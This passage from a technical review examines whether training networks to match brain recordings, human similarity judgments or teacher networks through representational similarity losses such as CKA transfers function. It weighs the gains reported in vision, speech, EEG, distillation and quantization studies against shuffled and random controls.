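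The unthresholded pixel target did not work as well as the cortical one, however, so the cortical similarities are not just pixel similarities. Attias and colleagues point out that the cortical similarities cover a wider range than the pixel similarities. Thresholding also spreads out the pixel similarities, so the spread may matter more than the exact ordering of the image pairs. The thresholded target also had an extra setting to tune. Attias and colleagues chose the threshold and α by checking that a network became more robust while keeping at least 90% of its original accuracy on clean images.

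As few as 100 images were enough for a meaningful gain. A network can learn little about how a visual system works in general from so few images, but they may be enough to make it rely less on fine detail.

The pixel result applies to an early visual area. Pixel similarity would probably be a much worse substitute for recordings from inferior temporal cortex, where responses depend more on what an object is. A fairer control there would be a training target taken from another network that recognizes objects.

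### Monkey recordings and random numbers

Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019), in *Improved object recognition using neural networks*, focused more on accuracy than on noise. They used existing recordings of 392 V1 neurons from three anesthetized monkeys, made over ten sessions with 270 natural images. For each session they computed the cosine similarity between the responses to every pair of images, and they averaged the ten tables into one target. They then trained CORnet-Z, a small image network, to classify CIFAR-100 photographs while also minimizing a similarity loss, the squared difference between the target and the same kind of table for an early layer of the network. They applied the similarity loss only during the first 10 of 100 passes through the training data, and keeping it on throughout gave a similar benefit.

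Over ten random starts, networks trained with the similarity loss classified new photographs slightly but reliably better than networks trained without it. The best setting kept the weighted similarity loss at a tenth of the classification loss, and much larger weights reduced accuracy. Federer and colleagues also examined the kinds of mistakes the networks made. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 larger categories, so confusing a mouse with a hamster is a milder error than confusing it with a skyscraper.

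| Target of the similarity loss | Errors that stayed within the right category |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
| V1 recordings | 23.9% |
| Shuffled V1 recordings | 23.9% |
| Random numbers with the mean and variance of V1 | 23.7% |
| Random numbers with a much higher mean | 22.6% |

Shuffling the recordings made no difference to the errors and hardly any to accuracy, which was slightly higher with the real recordings. The shuffle reassigned the images separately for each neuron, which removed all information about how the neurons responded together to any image.

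The last two rows suggest what the networks gained from these targets. Federer and colleagues didn't center the responses before computing the cosine. For independent random responses with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected similarity between two images is roughly μ²/(μ² + σ²). With the V1 mean of 0.495 and standard deviation of 0.582, this is about 0.42. With a mean of 5 and the same standard deviation, it is 0.99. The first random target therefore trains the network to keep any two images moderately distinct, and the second trains it to give nearly the same response to every image. Shuffling the recordings preserves each neuron's mean and variance, and therefore the average similarity.

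This fits another of their observations, that units in the matched layer responded more variably across images after training on the V1 target. Greater variability can't be the whole explanation, because it kept growing at large weights while accuracy fell. Still, a researcher could apparently get most of the benefit by choosing a single sensible value for the average similarity between images.

Matching deeper layers to recordings from later visual areas, either V4 or inferior temporal cortex, lowered accuracy below that of the ordinary network. Federer and colleagues caution that they may not have found the right settings for these areas, and that another laboratory had normalized the data differently.

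Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, obtained larger gains from the same V1 recordings. They argued that a few hundred neurons are too small a sample to dictate the geometry of a whole layer, and that some of the recorded neurons are mostly noise. Their loss uses deep canonical correlation analysis. One small network reduces the layer's response to each image to ten numbers, a second small network does the same for the recordings, and the loss rewards correlation between the two sets of numbers:

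total loss = λ × (−average correlation) + (1 − λ) × classification loss

Training adjusts the two small networks along with the image network, so unreliable neurons need not affect the loss. But the loss is also a very loose constraint, because any correspondence that the small networks can learn counts as a match, even a highly nonlinear one.

With real recordings and λ at 0.5, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 47.4% to 52.3%, and the network put 64.5% of images in the right larger category, up from 59%. With shuffled recordings and the best λ for them, accuracy came within 0.4 points of the result for real recordings, so at least 4.5 points of the 4.9-point gain did not depend on how V1 responds to particular images. Random numbers gave similar results, even when they didn't share V1's mean and variance. Real recordings always did best, followed by shuffled recordings, random numbers with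 V1's mean and variance, and other random numbers, but the differences were small.

The gain was also smaller in a stronger network. ResNet-50 reached 68.14% accuracy without the similarity loss and at best 68.61% with it, and larger values of λ lowered accuracy.

The differences between training targets were clearer under adversarial attack. Pirlot and colleagues used a method that changes every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the classification loss. Against weak and moderate attacks, the network trained on real recordings was more robust than the one trained on shuffled recordings, although the two were about equally accurate on clean images. Against stronger attacks, a network trained on random numbers was more robust than the one trained on real recordings. Those attacks made the images very hard to recognize, so the results for weaker attacks are more informative.

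Pirlot and colleagues conclude that the brain's detailed image representations provide some protection. Their controls support a slightly weaker conclusion, that some information about the images provides protection. None of the controls contained such information, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the monkey's neural representation of the images from the effect of information already in the pixels. Given what Attias and colleagues found with mouse V1, a pixel target might have worked just as well.

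### Speech models and brain scans

Shuffled brain recordings were much less useful for training speech models. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) started from three trained models, Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and the encoder of Whisper, each with about 90 million parameters. They used functional MRI scans of eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. For each listener, they trained a separate copy of the model to predict the scans from the audio, using 24 of the 27 stories for training, two for validation and one for testing. The loss was the squared error over 30,000 to 50,000 reliable voxels, which is a regression loss rather than a comparison of similarity tables.

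On the held-out story, the match to language areas rose by about 30% for Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT but did not rise significantly for Whisper. The match also depended less on low-level sound features in all three models. More importantly for functional similarity, the models got better at recognizing words and speech sounds, and at every other task Moussa and colleagues tried except judging a speaker's emotion. These gains are harder to explain as Goodharting, because none of the tasks appeared in the loss.

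They compared this brain-tuning with several alternatives:

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Scans in shuffled blocks | Worse than the original model on most tasks, and a poorer match to the brain |
| Representations from a larger speech model | As good as the original model or better, but generally below brain-tuning |
| No brain target, only more training on the same audio | About the same as the original model |
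| Representations from text models | Better than the original model on two tasks |

The first row shows that the pairing of scans and audio mattered, and the second shows that copying a bigger model was not an adequate replacement for the scans. Together they are better evidence that the recordings contribute something than any of the image experiments provide. The last row weakens this evidence a little, because the two tasks that improved with the text models were also the ones that brain-tuning helped most. Speech models tend to represent how words sound better than what they mean, and both brain scans and text models can supply information about meaning. The scans could therefore help for much the same reason as a text model, even if they contain some information that the text models lack.

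The speech results may differ from the image results because the models had different starting points. The image networks started from random weights, and early in training a constraint that keeps responses varied can improve learning whatever its source. The speech models had already learned good representations, so an arbitrary target was more likely to damage them than improve them. Beating a shuffled control is weaker evidence of a benefit when the control has harmed the model. However, the brain-tuned speech models also beat the original ones, which is a more demanding test.

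The comparison is less clear-cut for text models. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* found that models trained to predict the brain badly did worse on linguistic tasks, but it also included models trained to predict it well. Merlin and Toneva fine-tuned BERT, GPT2 and a small Llama model on a chapter of *Harry Potter* or on transcripts of spoken stories, together with scans of people reading them. They tested the models on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning and other aspects of language. The brain-tuned models beat the control models in every setting.

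Merlin and Toneva designed their scrambled-scan control for the models trained to predict the brain badly. Besides scrambling the order of the scans, it reversed the training signal, so the model learned to make the scans harder to predict. The brain-tuned models therefore differed from the control both in how text was paired with scans and in whether training rewarded or punished good prediction. A proper shuffled control would have changed only the pairing. The brain-tuned models also beat the original, unmodified models in most settings, but the original models were better in some.

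*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) trained adapters, small modules added to a frozen model, to help predict brain scans. A control experiment changed which part of the stimulus each recording was paired with, but little else. It joined each person's recordings end to end in a random order, shifted them by between 7 and 55 hours of scan time, and cut them back into runs of the original lengths. Every target was still a real response from the same person and changed realistically over time, but it was paired with the wrong moment of the stimulus.

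A new linear readout was then fitted on correctly paired data for both versions, to make the comparison fair. Adapters trained on the true pairing raised the prediction score by 0.036. Adapters trained on shifted scans scored 0.073 below a control without adapter training, and did worse in 996 of 1,000 brain regions. The gain in prediction therefore depended on pairing the scans with the right stimuli. Each configuration was run only once, but a difference in nearly every region is unlikely to be due to chance. The test did not measure whether the adapters made the model better at anything except predicting scans.

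### A loss that aligns people with each other

A similarity loss can also fail to produce similarity that extends to new data, in which case the question of benefits doesn't arise. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, studied this with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. They aimed to make the representations of different people's brain activity more alike, not to make a network resemble a brain. Such alignment would help brain–computer interfaces, which often work poorly for new users because EEG signals differ so much between people.

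Nineteen people imagined five kinds of movement, such as moving the left hand or the tongue. Notaro and colleagues trained a network to recognize the imagined movement, with an added loss of λ × (1 − CKA) that rewarded similarity between people. They then used held-out data to build an RDM of the five movements for each person. Agreement is the rank correlation between two people's RDMs, averaged over pairs. The reliability ceiling is the lower estimate of the noise ceiling described earlier. The values below are averaged over three random seeds.

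| Weight λ | Highest CKA in training | Held-out agreement | Reliability ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.153 | 0.326 | 0.173 |
| 1 | 0.541 | 0.170 | 0.347 | 0.177 |
| 10 | 0.545 | 0.118 | 0.256 | 0.138 |
| 30 | 0.544 | 0.135 | 0.252 | 0.116 |

Training raised CKA on the training data by about 0.04 at every positive weight, and increasing the weight thirtyfold raised it no further. Held-out agreement did not reliably improve. It was 0.018 lower at a weight of 30 than at 0, but this difference is much smaller than the standard deviation between seeds, which was 0.085 at a weight of 0, so the data don't show that the loss reduced agreement. Accuracy at recognizing the movements changed little, from 24.8% to 23.6%, where guessing would give 20%.

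The gap between agreement and the ceiling, shown in the last column, narrowed by a third as the weight rose from 0 to 30. It narrowed because the ceiling fell, meaning that the RDMs had less in common with the group average, while agreement stayed low. Researchers often judge a score by how close it comes to the ceiling, so they could easily mistake the narrower gap for an improvement. Dividing agreement by the ceiling would mislead in the same way, because the ratio rises from 0.47 to 0.54.

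A simpler kind of alignment had no effect on agreement. Notaro and colleagues re-expressed each person's signals relative to that person's own average, a standard step in this field. Before this step, a classifier could identify the person from a single trial 96% of the time, and afterwards it did no better than chance. The RDMs changed only by rounding error. They proved that this must happen because the distance used to build the RDMs is invariant to the transformation. The step can still help a decoder that works across people, since it gives everyone's data the same center.

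Real EEG can't show how much structure people truly share, so Notaro and colleagues also built twelve artificial subjects with a known true agreement of 0.30. A network trained on the artificial data gave a measured agreement of 0.46. They then applied a flexible alignment that matched the variances and correlations of each subject's features to a common reference. Measured agreement rose to 0.84, and the gap to the ceiling shrank from 0.165 to 0.061. The alignment looked successful by both of the usual measures, but it had made the subjects' features more alike.

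## Does fitting human similarity judgments make a model represent things as people do?

Researchers can also train a model on people's judgments of which things are alike, rather than on brain recordings. The largest set of these judgments uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 objects. More than 12,000 people made 4.7 million choices, each time picking the odd one out of three random photographs. When 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets, one person's choice matched the most common choice among the others 67.8% of the time. This is the noise ceiling, and guessing would score 33.3%.

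### Predicting the odd one out

If two of the three images are very similar, the third is probably the odd one out. Let S(b, c) be the inner product of a model's responses to images b and c. Each pair gets a value that grows with its similarity:

v(b, c) = exp(S(b, c)/T)

The model's predicted probability that people will pick a is the value of the other two images as a share of the total for all three pairs:

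p(a) = v(b, c) / [v(a, b) + v(a, c) + v(b, c)]

A higher temperature T makes the choices more random. In system A from the earlier example, the similarity is 3 for cat and horse, −3 for cat and bicycle, and −5 for horse and bicycle. With T = 5, the bicycle is chosen as the odd one out with probability 0.67, the horse with probability 0.20 and the cat with probability 0.13. With T = 1, the bicycle is chosen with probability above 0.99.

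To fit a frozen model, whose own weights stay fixed, a researcher multiplies its responses X by a matrix W and computes the similarities from the result:

S = XWWᵀXᵀ

A program then adjusts W to raise the probability of the choices people made, with a penalty to limit overfitting. For a layer of 768 units, W has about 590,000 entries. An early version of the idea, in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017), learned only a set of weights on the network's features.

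Fitting W can reverse a model's answers. If W makes A's size unit three times as strong, the similarity between cat and bicycle rises to 5, the other two similarities become negative, and the horse becomes the odd one out. The same network can therefore predict the choices of people who group by kind or of people who group by size. System B has no size unit, and no W makes the horse its most likely odd one out, because its centered responses to the cat and the bicycle are opposites and remain so after any linear map.

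### Can the best fit identify the right model?

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the model that best predicts a set of choices is the one that produced them. Nobody knows the right model for real people, so they simulated choices from known models. They fitted a W for each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million human choices, and tuned T until the simulated choices were as variable as people's. In each simulation, one fitted model produced all the choices. They then refitted all 20 models to those choices from scratch and compared the models' predictions for images left out of the fitting.

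With a few thousand triplets, the method picked the model that had produced the choices less than 20% of the time. Its success rate was still below 50% with 100,000 triplets and below 80% with 4.2 million. Picking at random would succeed 5% of the time, so the method does carry information, but few experiments have millions of choices. Reducing every model to the same number of features did not help, and adding ten more models lowered the success rate to about 70%. With those 30 models, the one picked had the right type of training (with labels, with images alone or with captioned images) only 73.7% of the time.

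Flexible fitting reduces the differences between models that the comparison depends on. Each W is fitted to the same human choices, so the distances between images in all 20 models moved toward one arrangement. Rival models can shift the same way when they are refitted to simulated choices. Avitan and Golan found that the models whose distances had changed most in the first fit were the hardest to identify, probably because such a model has to repeat a large change while the penalty pulls it back toward its original arrangement. A rival that starts closer to the human arrangement needs to change less, and can predict the simulated choices better than the model that produced them. One version of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, often did. Models with a high effective dimensionality after fitting were also harder to identify.

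A less flexible W makes the models easier to tell apart but worse at predicting people. On the real human choices, several models with a full W came close to the noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others. A high score after fitting therefore shows that a model's features can be reweighted and mixed to predict human choices, but it is weak evidence about how the model arranged objects before fitting. Metrics that ignore linear maps have a similar problem, although here the penalty and the held-out images limit the freedom of W.

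The exact percentages depend on the set of models, and the simulations cover only this one task. The simulated task is also easier than a real experiment in one respect, because the right model is always among the candidates, while in a real experiment none of the candidates is a human mind.

Training a model to be more human-like is a different aim from finding out which model is already human-like. For the first aim, it does no harm if all models end up with the same arrangement of representations, as long as that arrangement is the human one and the models keep their other abilities.

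### What a naive fit damages

In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues found that a simple fit can make a model lose some of those abilities. Their naive fit penalized large entries in W, which shrinks any direction that doesn't help predict the choices. Three random objects rarely include two breeds of dog, so separating breeds does little to help predict the choices. After the naive fit of a CLIP model, only 12.2% of 50,000 test photographs kept the same nearest neighbor.

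Their solution, called gLocal, uses a different penalty and adds a second loss:

total loss = (1 − α) × odd-one-out loss + α × neighbor loss + λ × ‖W − γI‖²

The last term pulls W toward γI, a multiple of the identity matrix, with γ set to the best value, so directions that the choices don't involve stay as they were. The neighbor loss converts each image's similarities to all other images into probabilities that favor the closest ones, and penalizes changes in those probabilities. With gLocal, 76.3% of the photographs kept their nearest neighbor. With the new penalty alone, 73.7% did, so it provided most of the protection.

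The table shows results for one CLIP model. The middle three rows give rank correlations with human judgments that were not used in the fitting.

| Test | Original | Naive fit | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy on new objects | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| People arranging pictures on a screen, first set | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| People arranging pictures on a screen, second set | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
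| People rating pairs of pictures | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Classifying images from five examples per class | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |

The naive fit is an example of strong Goodharting, since it lowered accuracy at classifying from five examples by 20 points. None of the four human tests detects this loss, because they mostly measure how people group broad categories. A model can therefore transfer well to new human data despite a serious loss elsewhere. CKA doesn't detect the loss either. By that measure, the gLocal representation was closer to the naive one than to the original, because the two fits changed the largest principal components in similar ways.

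As a control, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted gLocal to choices that deliberately differed from people's. This either left the model unchanged or made it substantially worse at later tasks, so the benefits depended on what people chose. However, deliberately wrong choices are a harsher comparison than shuffled ones. When fitted to people's actual choices, models trained only on ImageNet improved at classifying broad categories but hardly at anything else.

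### Transfer to judgments outside the training data

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) went on to change the networks' own weights in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced when *Nature* published it. When they fine-tuned two networks directly on the THINGS choices, the networks overfitted and in almost all cases became worse at classifying ImageNet photographs from one example per class.

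The AligNet method therefore uses a teacher model, made by fitting a linear transformation of a large image–text model to the human choices, including estimates of how much people would disagree about each triplet. The teacher labeled 10 million triplets of ImageNet photographs, each with two images from one cluster and a third from another. Student networks learned to reproduce the teacher's three probabilities for each triplet, while a penalty on the squared change in their weights kept the weights close to their original values.

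To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. The table shows how often one student, a transformer trained to classify ImageNet, agreed with the majority. The third column is a control in which the teacher was never fitted to human judgments.

| Images in the triplet | Original | Unfitted teacher | Human-fitted teacher | One person with the others' majority |
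|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% | 61.9% |
| One category | 46.0% | 57.0% | 60.0% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 88.7% | 91.7% | 94.0% | 89.2% |

A model can score higher than the last column by reliably giving the majority's answer, since individual people often disagree with the majority. Much of this student's improvement came from copying a stronger model, but the human judgments added more than 11 points in the first row. The evidence is clearer for DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images. DINOv2's agreement with people fell on all three kinds of triplet when it copied the unfitted teacher and rose when it copied the fitted one.

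The students also became less certain on the triplets that took people longer. For triplets from three categories, the correlation between model uncertainty and response time rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. The students were not trained on response times, but the estimates of human disagreement probably helped, because people take longer on triplets they disagree about.

These results count against pure Goodharting. If the students had learned only the peculiarities of the THINGS choices, they should not have predicted different people's choices about different photographs, or how long those choices took. The transfer also held when people arranged pictures on a screen instead of picking the odd one out.

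All of this evidence concerns similarity between photographs of objects, and much of it concerns broad categories. People made the new choices using photographs from ImageNet, the collection the student models had trained on. Within single categories, agreement with people's ratings improved for animals and cars but not for fruit, furniture or vegetables, a difference that Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute to the mix of objects in the THINGS dataset. The models' judgments of which distorted image patch looks closest to an original hardly changed. None of the controls rules out the possibility that a target computed from a dictionary's category tree, with no human choices, would produce much of the same improvement.

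The seven students' accuracy on THINGS also became much more similar. It ranged from 34.8% to 51.2% before training and from 59.4% to 62.5% afterwards. As the simulations with known models would suggest, the final score does not indicate which student was closest to people before training.

There is some evidence that alignment with human similarity judgments carries over to other measures. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that models aligned with human perception make it easier to decode images from brain activity. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision models and found that those closer to people's broad similarity judgments had features that people could interpret more easily. This correlation across six models doesn't show that training on the judgments would make features easier to interpret.

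### Which tasks gain and which lose

AligNet students got better at classifying images from one example per class in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Students of a teacher that hadn't been fitted to human judgments improved nearly as much, so most of the gain came from the teacher rather than the human judgments. The human-fitted teacher did better in 80 of 110 comparisons, a small but statistically significant advantage.

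Other human judgments help with different tasks. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, fine-tuned networks on NIGHTS, a set of 20,000 triplets of computer-generated images. Each triplet had a reference image and two variations with roughly the same content, and people chose the variation that looked more like the reference. The variations differed in pose, layout, color or number of objects. The loss was zero only if the network placed the chosen variation closer to the reference than the other one by a set margin.

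| Task | Effect of fine-tuning on NIGHTS |
|---|---|
| Counting objects | better in 35 of 36 comparisons |
| Estimating depth | better in 27 of 36 |
| Dividing an image into labeled regions | better in 16 of 20 |
| Finding the same garment in another photograph | better for all six models |
| Classifying natural photographs | often worse |

The fine-tuning loss included none of these tasks, so the gains are real transfer. The gains in counting are less surprising than they look, because many NIGHTS triplets differ in the number of objects, so people's choices contain information about counting. Sundaram and colleagues report that performance fell on some datasets, including photographs of flowers and pets, and suggest that the networks became worse at separating categories that look alike. By contrast, AligNet training made DINOv2 2.7 times as accurate on pet photographs when it had one example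 of each breed.

Sundaram and colleagues also trained networks on equal numbers of triplets from several sources. NIGHTS improved counting and garment retrieval most, while THINGS made both worse. Triplets built from ImageNet labels made little difference, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gains. Both NIGHTS and THINGS record human similarity judgments, but people attend to pose, color and number when answering the NIGHTS question, and mostly to what the objects are when answering the THINGS question. A network can therefore agree better with people on one question and get worse at tasks that depend on the features people use to answer the other.

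## Does a student network trained to match a teacher's representations inherit its function?

Students trained to match a teacher's representations usually inherit only part of the teacher's function. They often become more accurate, and sometimes agree with the teacher more often, but they rarely become copies of it unless they start out very close to it. If a similarity loss can pass on function, it should do so in this setting, called knowledge distillation, because a researcher can run the teacher on any input and compare its answers with the student's. When the target is a brain or a set of human judgments, nobody knows exactly what function the network should acquire.

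### Four losses

Let X be the student's responses to a batch of b items and Y the teacher's, with K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ as before. Direct feature matching, the method of the early thin-and-deep students, trains a linear map W along with the student:

direct loss = ‖Y − XW‖² / ‖Y‖²

Similarity-preserving distillation, which Frederick Tung and Greg Mori introduced in 2019, compares the two similarity tables after scaling each row to length 1:

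similarity loss = ‖K′ − L′‖² / b²

K′ and L′ are the scaled tables. If the responses are centered and all rows of each table have the same length before scaling, this loss equals 2(1 − CKA)/b.

Relational distillation compares distances. It divides each distance by the average distance in the batch, so that overall scale doesn't matter:

relational loss = average over pairs of h(dᵢⱼ(X)/μ(X) − dᵢⱼ(Y)/μ(Y))

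The function h is half the squared difference for small differences and grows linearly for large ones. Another version compares the angles formed by three items. The fourth loss is 1 − CKA(X, Y).

The table shows the four losses when the teacher is system A from the earlier example, which has an animal–vehicle unit and a size unit. Direct matching uses the best possible W.

| Student | Direct | Similarity | Relational | 1 − CKA |
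|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rotated by 45° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A with the size unit ten times as strong | 0 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| B, which has no size information | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.06 |

Direct matching gives the second student a lower loss than B, while the other three losses are lower for B. If the teacher sorts things by size, only the second student could do the same.

Training programs compute these losses on one small batch at a time. Direct matching uses the same W for every batch, which links representations across batches, but the other three losses compare only items in the same batch. A batch of 256 images contains 32,640 pairs. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so any two images share a batch about once in 5,000 passes through the data. After 100 passes, the loss has compared only about 2% of all pairs. With 1,000 equally common classes, only about 33 pairs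 in each batch come from the same class. The batches therefore provide far more information about how the teacher separates classes than about how it arranges images within a class.

### Accuracy and fidelity

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a student's accuracy from its fidelity to the teacher. Accuracy is how often the student gives the correct answer. Fidelity is how closely its outputs match the teacher's, whether the teacher is right or wrong. The paper's simplest measure of fidelity is agreement, the share of test inputs for which both networks rank the same label first.

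Accurate networks agree on many inputs however they were trained, so a student's agreement with its teacher needs a control. For example, networks with 95% and 75% accuracy must agree on at least 70% of inputs. Stanton and colleagues therefore also trained students on a different teacher and measured how often they agreed with the first. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

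In one experiment, teacher and student were both ResNet-20 networks, and the student learned only from the teacher's outputs on CIFAR-100 photographs. CKA between them was 0.94, 0.93 and 0.89 in three successive stages of the network, but they disagreed on 23% of test images. Starting the student from the teacher's initial random weights raised CKA by about 0.01 and did not change how often the two networks agreed. Two networks can therefore have a CKA of about 0.9 and still disagree often, even when CKA was not a training objective.

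The student could have copied the teacher perfectly, since the two networks had the same architecture, but training didn't find that solution. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, the student converged to a poor solution. At 37.5%, it reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher on the training data.

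Higher fidelity to the teacher can also come with lower accuracy. When a student learned from a teacher of the same design, adding artificial images to the training data raised its agreement with the teacher but lowered its accuracy. A student can only outperform its teacher by disagreeing with it. When the teacher was a more accurate ensemble of three networks, agreement and accuracy rose together.

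Later measurements are also mixed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong correlation between student-teacher agreement and the accuracy gained from distillation, especially on small datasets, though agreement never reached 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between agreement and student performance in language models.

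### What the student copies

A student may become more accurate without inheriting anything from its teacher. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) replaced the teacher's outputs with a target that gave every class the same probability. This target contains no knowledge, but training on it discourages overconfidence. In one test on small photographs, students trained this way reached 65.7% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for the best students of a real teacher and 64.0% for networks trained without either.

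They also tested direct feature matching, using a small language model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. Independently trained networks agreed with the teacher on about 75% of characters. Training a student to match the teacher's fourth block of layers raised agreement to 75.9%, and matching the fifth block raised it to 79.6%. In a separate experiment, matching the teacher's outputs gave 81.8%. Feature matching thus passed on some of the teacher's function, and passed on more when the matched block was closer to the output, but it passed on less than output matching did. Accuracy stayed between 57% and 58% in nearly all of these conditions.

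The students picked up the teacher's mistakes more readily than its correct answers. With output matching, agreement rose by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong and by about 2 where it was right. Feature matching showed the same imbalance, which was larger for the fifth block. Some of this is probably a ceiling effect, because an independent network already gives most of the teacher's correct answers, so agreement has less room to rise there.

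The way output matching works also contributes. For a wrong label k, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's raw score for that label is

pₖ(student) − α · pₖ(teacher)

where p is a network's probability for the label and α is the weight on the teacher. Gradient descent moves against this gradient, so any probability that the teacher gives to a wrong label pushes the student toward it. To test this, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a teacher on text in which "tha" replaced every "the". On ordinary test prompts, the teacher produced "tha" 454 times and an independently trained network about 106 times. A student that learned mostly from the teacher's outputs produced it about 436 times. Inheriting a teacher's function includes inheriting faults like this one, which a similarity loss has no way to tell apart from skills.

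### Repairing a quantized language model

Quantization makes a language model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely, which usually lowers its accuracy somewhat. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) describes a common way to recover accuracy in models reduced to a 4-bit format. The original model acts as the teacher, and the quantized model learns to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities.

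Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Matching*, added a CKA term to this repair and called the result CKA-QAD. The CKA term averages the mismatch between student and teacher over many layers, and the program rescales it at every step:

total loss = output loss + r × CKA mismatch, where r = output loss / CKA mismatch

The program treats r as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, so the similarity term has the same gradient as the logarithm of the mismatch, multiplied by the current output loss. As CKA approaches 1, r grows, so the last small differences affect training more than they would with a constant weight.

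The table gives percentages of correct answers on competition mathematics (AIME25), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-D) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Code | Average CKA | Last-layer CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano, original | 89.1 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quantized only | 85.0 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 0.993 | 0.983 |
| Output matching | 87.9 | 72.7 | 68.9 | 0.958 | 0.740 |
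| Output matching and CKA | 88.3 | 72.7 | 70.3 | 0.994 | 0.985 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, original | 79.6 | 63.2 | 62.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Quantized only | 62.9 | 58.8 | 55.4 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Output matching | 68.5 | 59.5 | 57.9 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Output matching and CKA | 72.3 | 61.1 | 59.8 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Representational similarity alone is a poor guide to function in this case. Quantization lowered Qwen's mathematics score by almost 17 points, even though its average CKA with the teacher still rounded to 1.00. Training the model to match the teacher's outputs then recovered 5.6 of those points but made its internal responses less similar to the teacher's. One possible reason is that CKA gives little weight to small components of the representations.

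Adding the CKA term helped on five of the six tests and made no difference on the sixth. On AIME25, a mathematics test, it closed about a third of the gap that output matching had left for Qwen. But the test has only 30 problems, so Qwen's gain of 3.8 points is about one extra problem solved. Nemotron's gain of 0.4 points is about two more correct answers out of 480 attempts.

Tu and colleagues argue that output matching alone lets the student reach the right outputs through shortcuts that damage its internal organization, and that the CKA term prevents this. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one. The quantized student starts with a CKA of about 0.99, so the extra term mostly keeps it close to where it began. A penalty on large weight changes might have much the same effect. Tu and colleagues report how many answers were correct but not how often the student and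 teacher gave the same answer. Their closest proxy for fidelity is the output loss on held-out data, which reached a set level after 4,350 steps with the CKA term and 4,500 without it.

*Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) tested the role of similarity by penalizing it. Ordinary self-distillation raised a quantized model's science accuracy by 6.51 points. A weak penalty on CKA with the teacher reduced the gain to 5.72 points, and a stronger one reduced it to 2.89. So the model recovers less if it has to move away from the teacher's representations, but, as with the vision models trained to avoid resembling a reference, this doesn't show that moving closer would help by itself.

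The quantized student also has the unusual advantage of sharing the teacher's architecture and having nearly the same weights. The small Qwen model that Yang and colleagues trained to match a larger one lacked this advantage, and it got worse at mathematics.

### A guide that knows nothing

A similarity loss can also connect networks of different designs. Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024), in *Training the Untrainable*, used it to help networks that normally learn a task badly. They called the second network a guide, spread its layers evenly over the student's, and trained the student on

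task loss + sum over matched layers of (1 − CKA)

with batches of 256. The guide's weights never changed. Some guides had already learned a task, while others had random weights.

| Student | Guide | Alone | Trained guide | Untrained guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep fully connected network | ResNet-18 | 1.7% | 7.5% | 13.1% |
| Wide fully connected network | ResNet-18 | 34.1% | 43.0% | 39.5% |
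| ResNet-50 without skip connections | ResNet-50 | 70.0% | 78.9% | 68.2% |
| Recurrent network, copying numbers | Transformer | 14.4% | 23.3% | 42.6% |
| Transformer, counting ones | Recurrent network | 72.0% | 78.5% | 70.4% |

The first three rows show how often the correct ImageNet label was among the network's top five predictions. In the last row, the task is to determine whether a string contains an even number of ones. The untrained ResNet-18 was right only 0.24% of the time, which is worse than chance, but it was the better guide for the deep fully connected network.

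An untrained network has not learned the task, but its architecture still affects which inputs it represents as similar. Convolutional layers respond similarly to similar photographs even when their filters are random, while a fully connected network has no particular tendency to do so. By training to match a convolutional guide's similarity table, the fully connected network can acquire part of what the convolutional design provides without training. Subramaniam and colleagues call this the transfer of an architectural prior.

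The ResNet-50 results fit this explanation. The student was a ResNet-50 without skip connections, which let signals bypass layers. It already had the convolutional design, and a trained guide helped it but an untrained one did not, so the useful part in that case was something the guide had learned.

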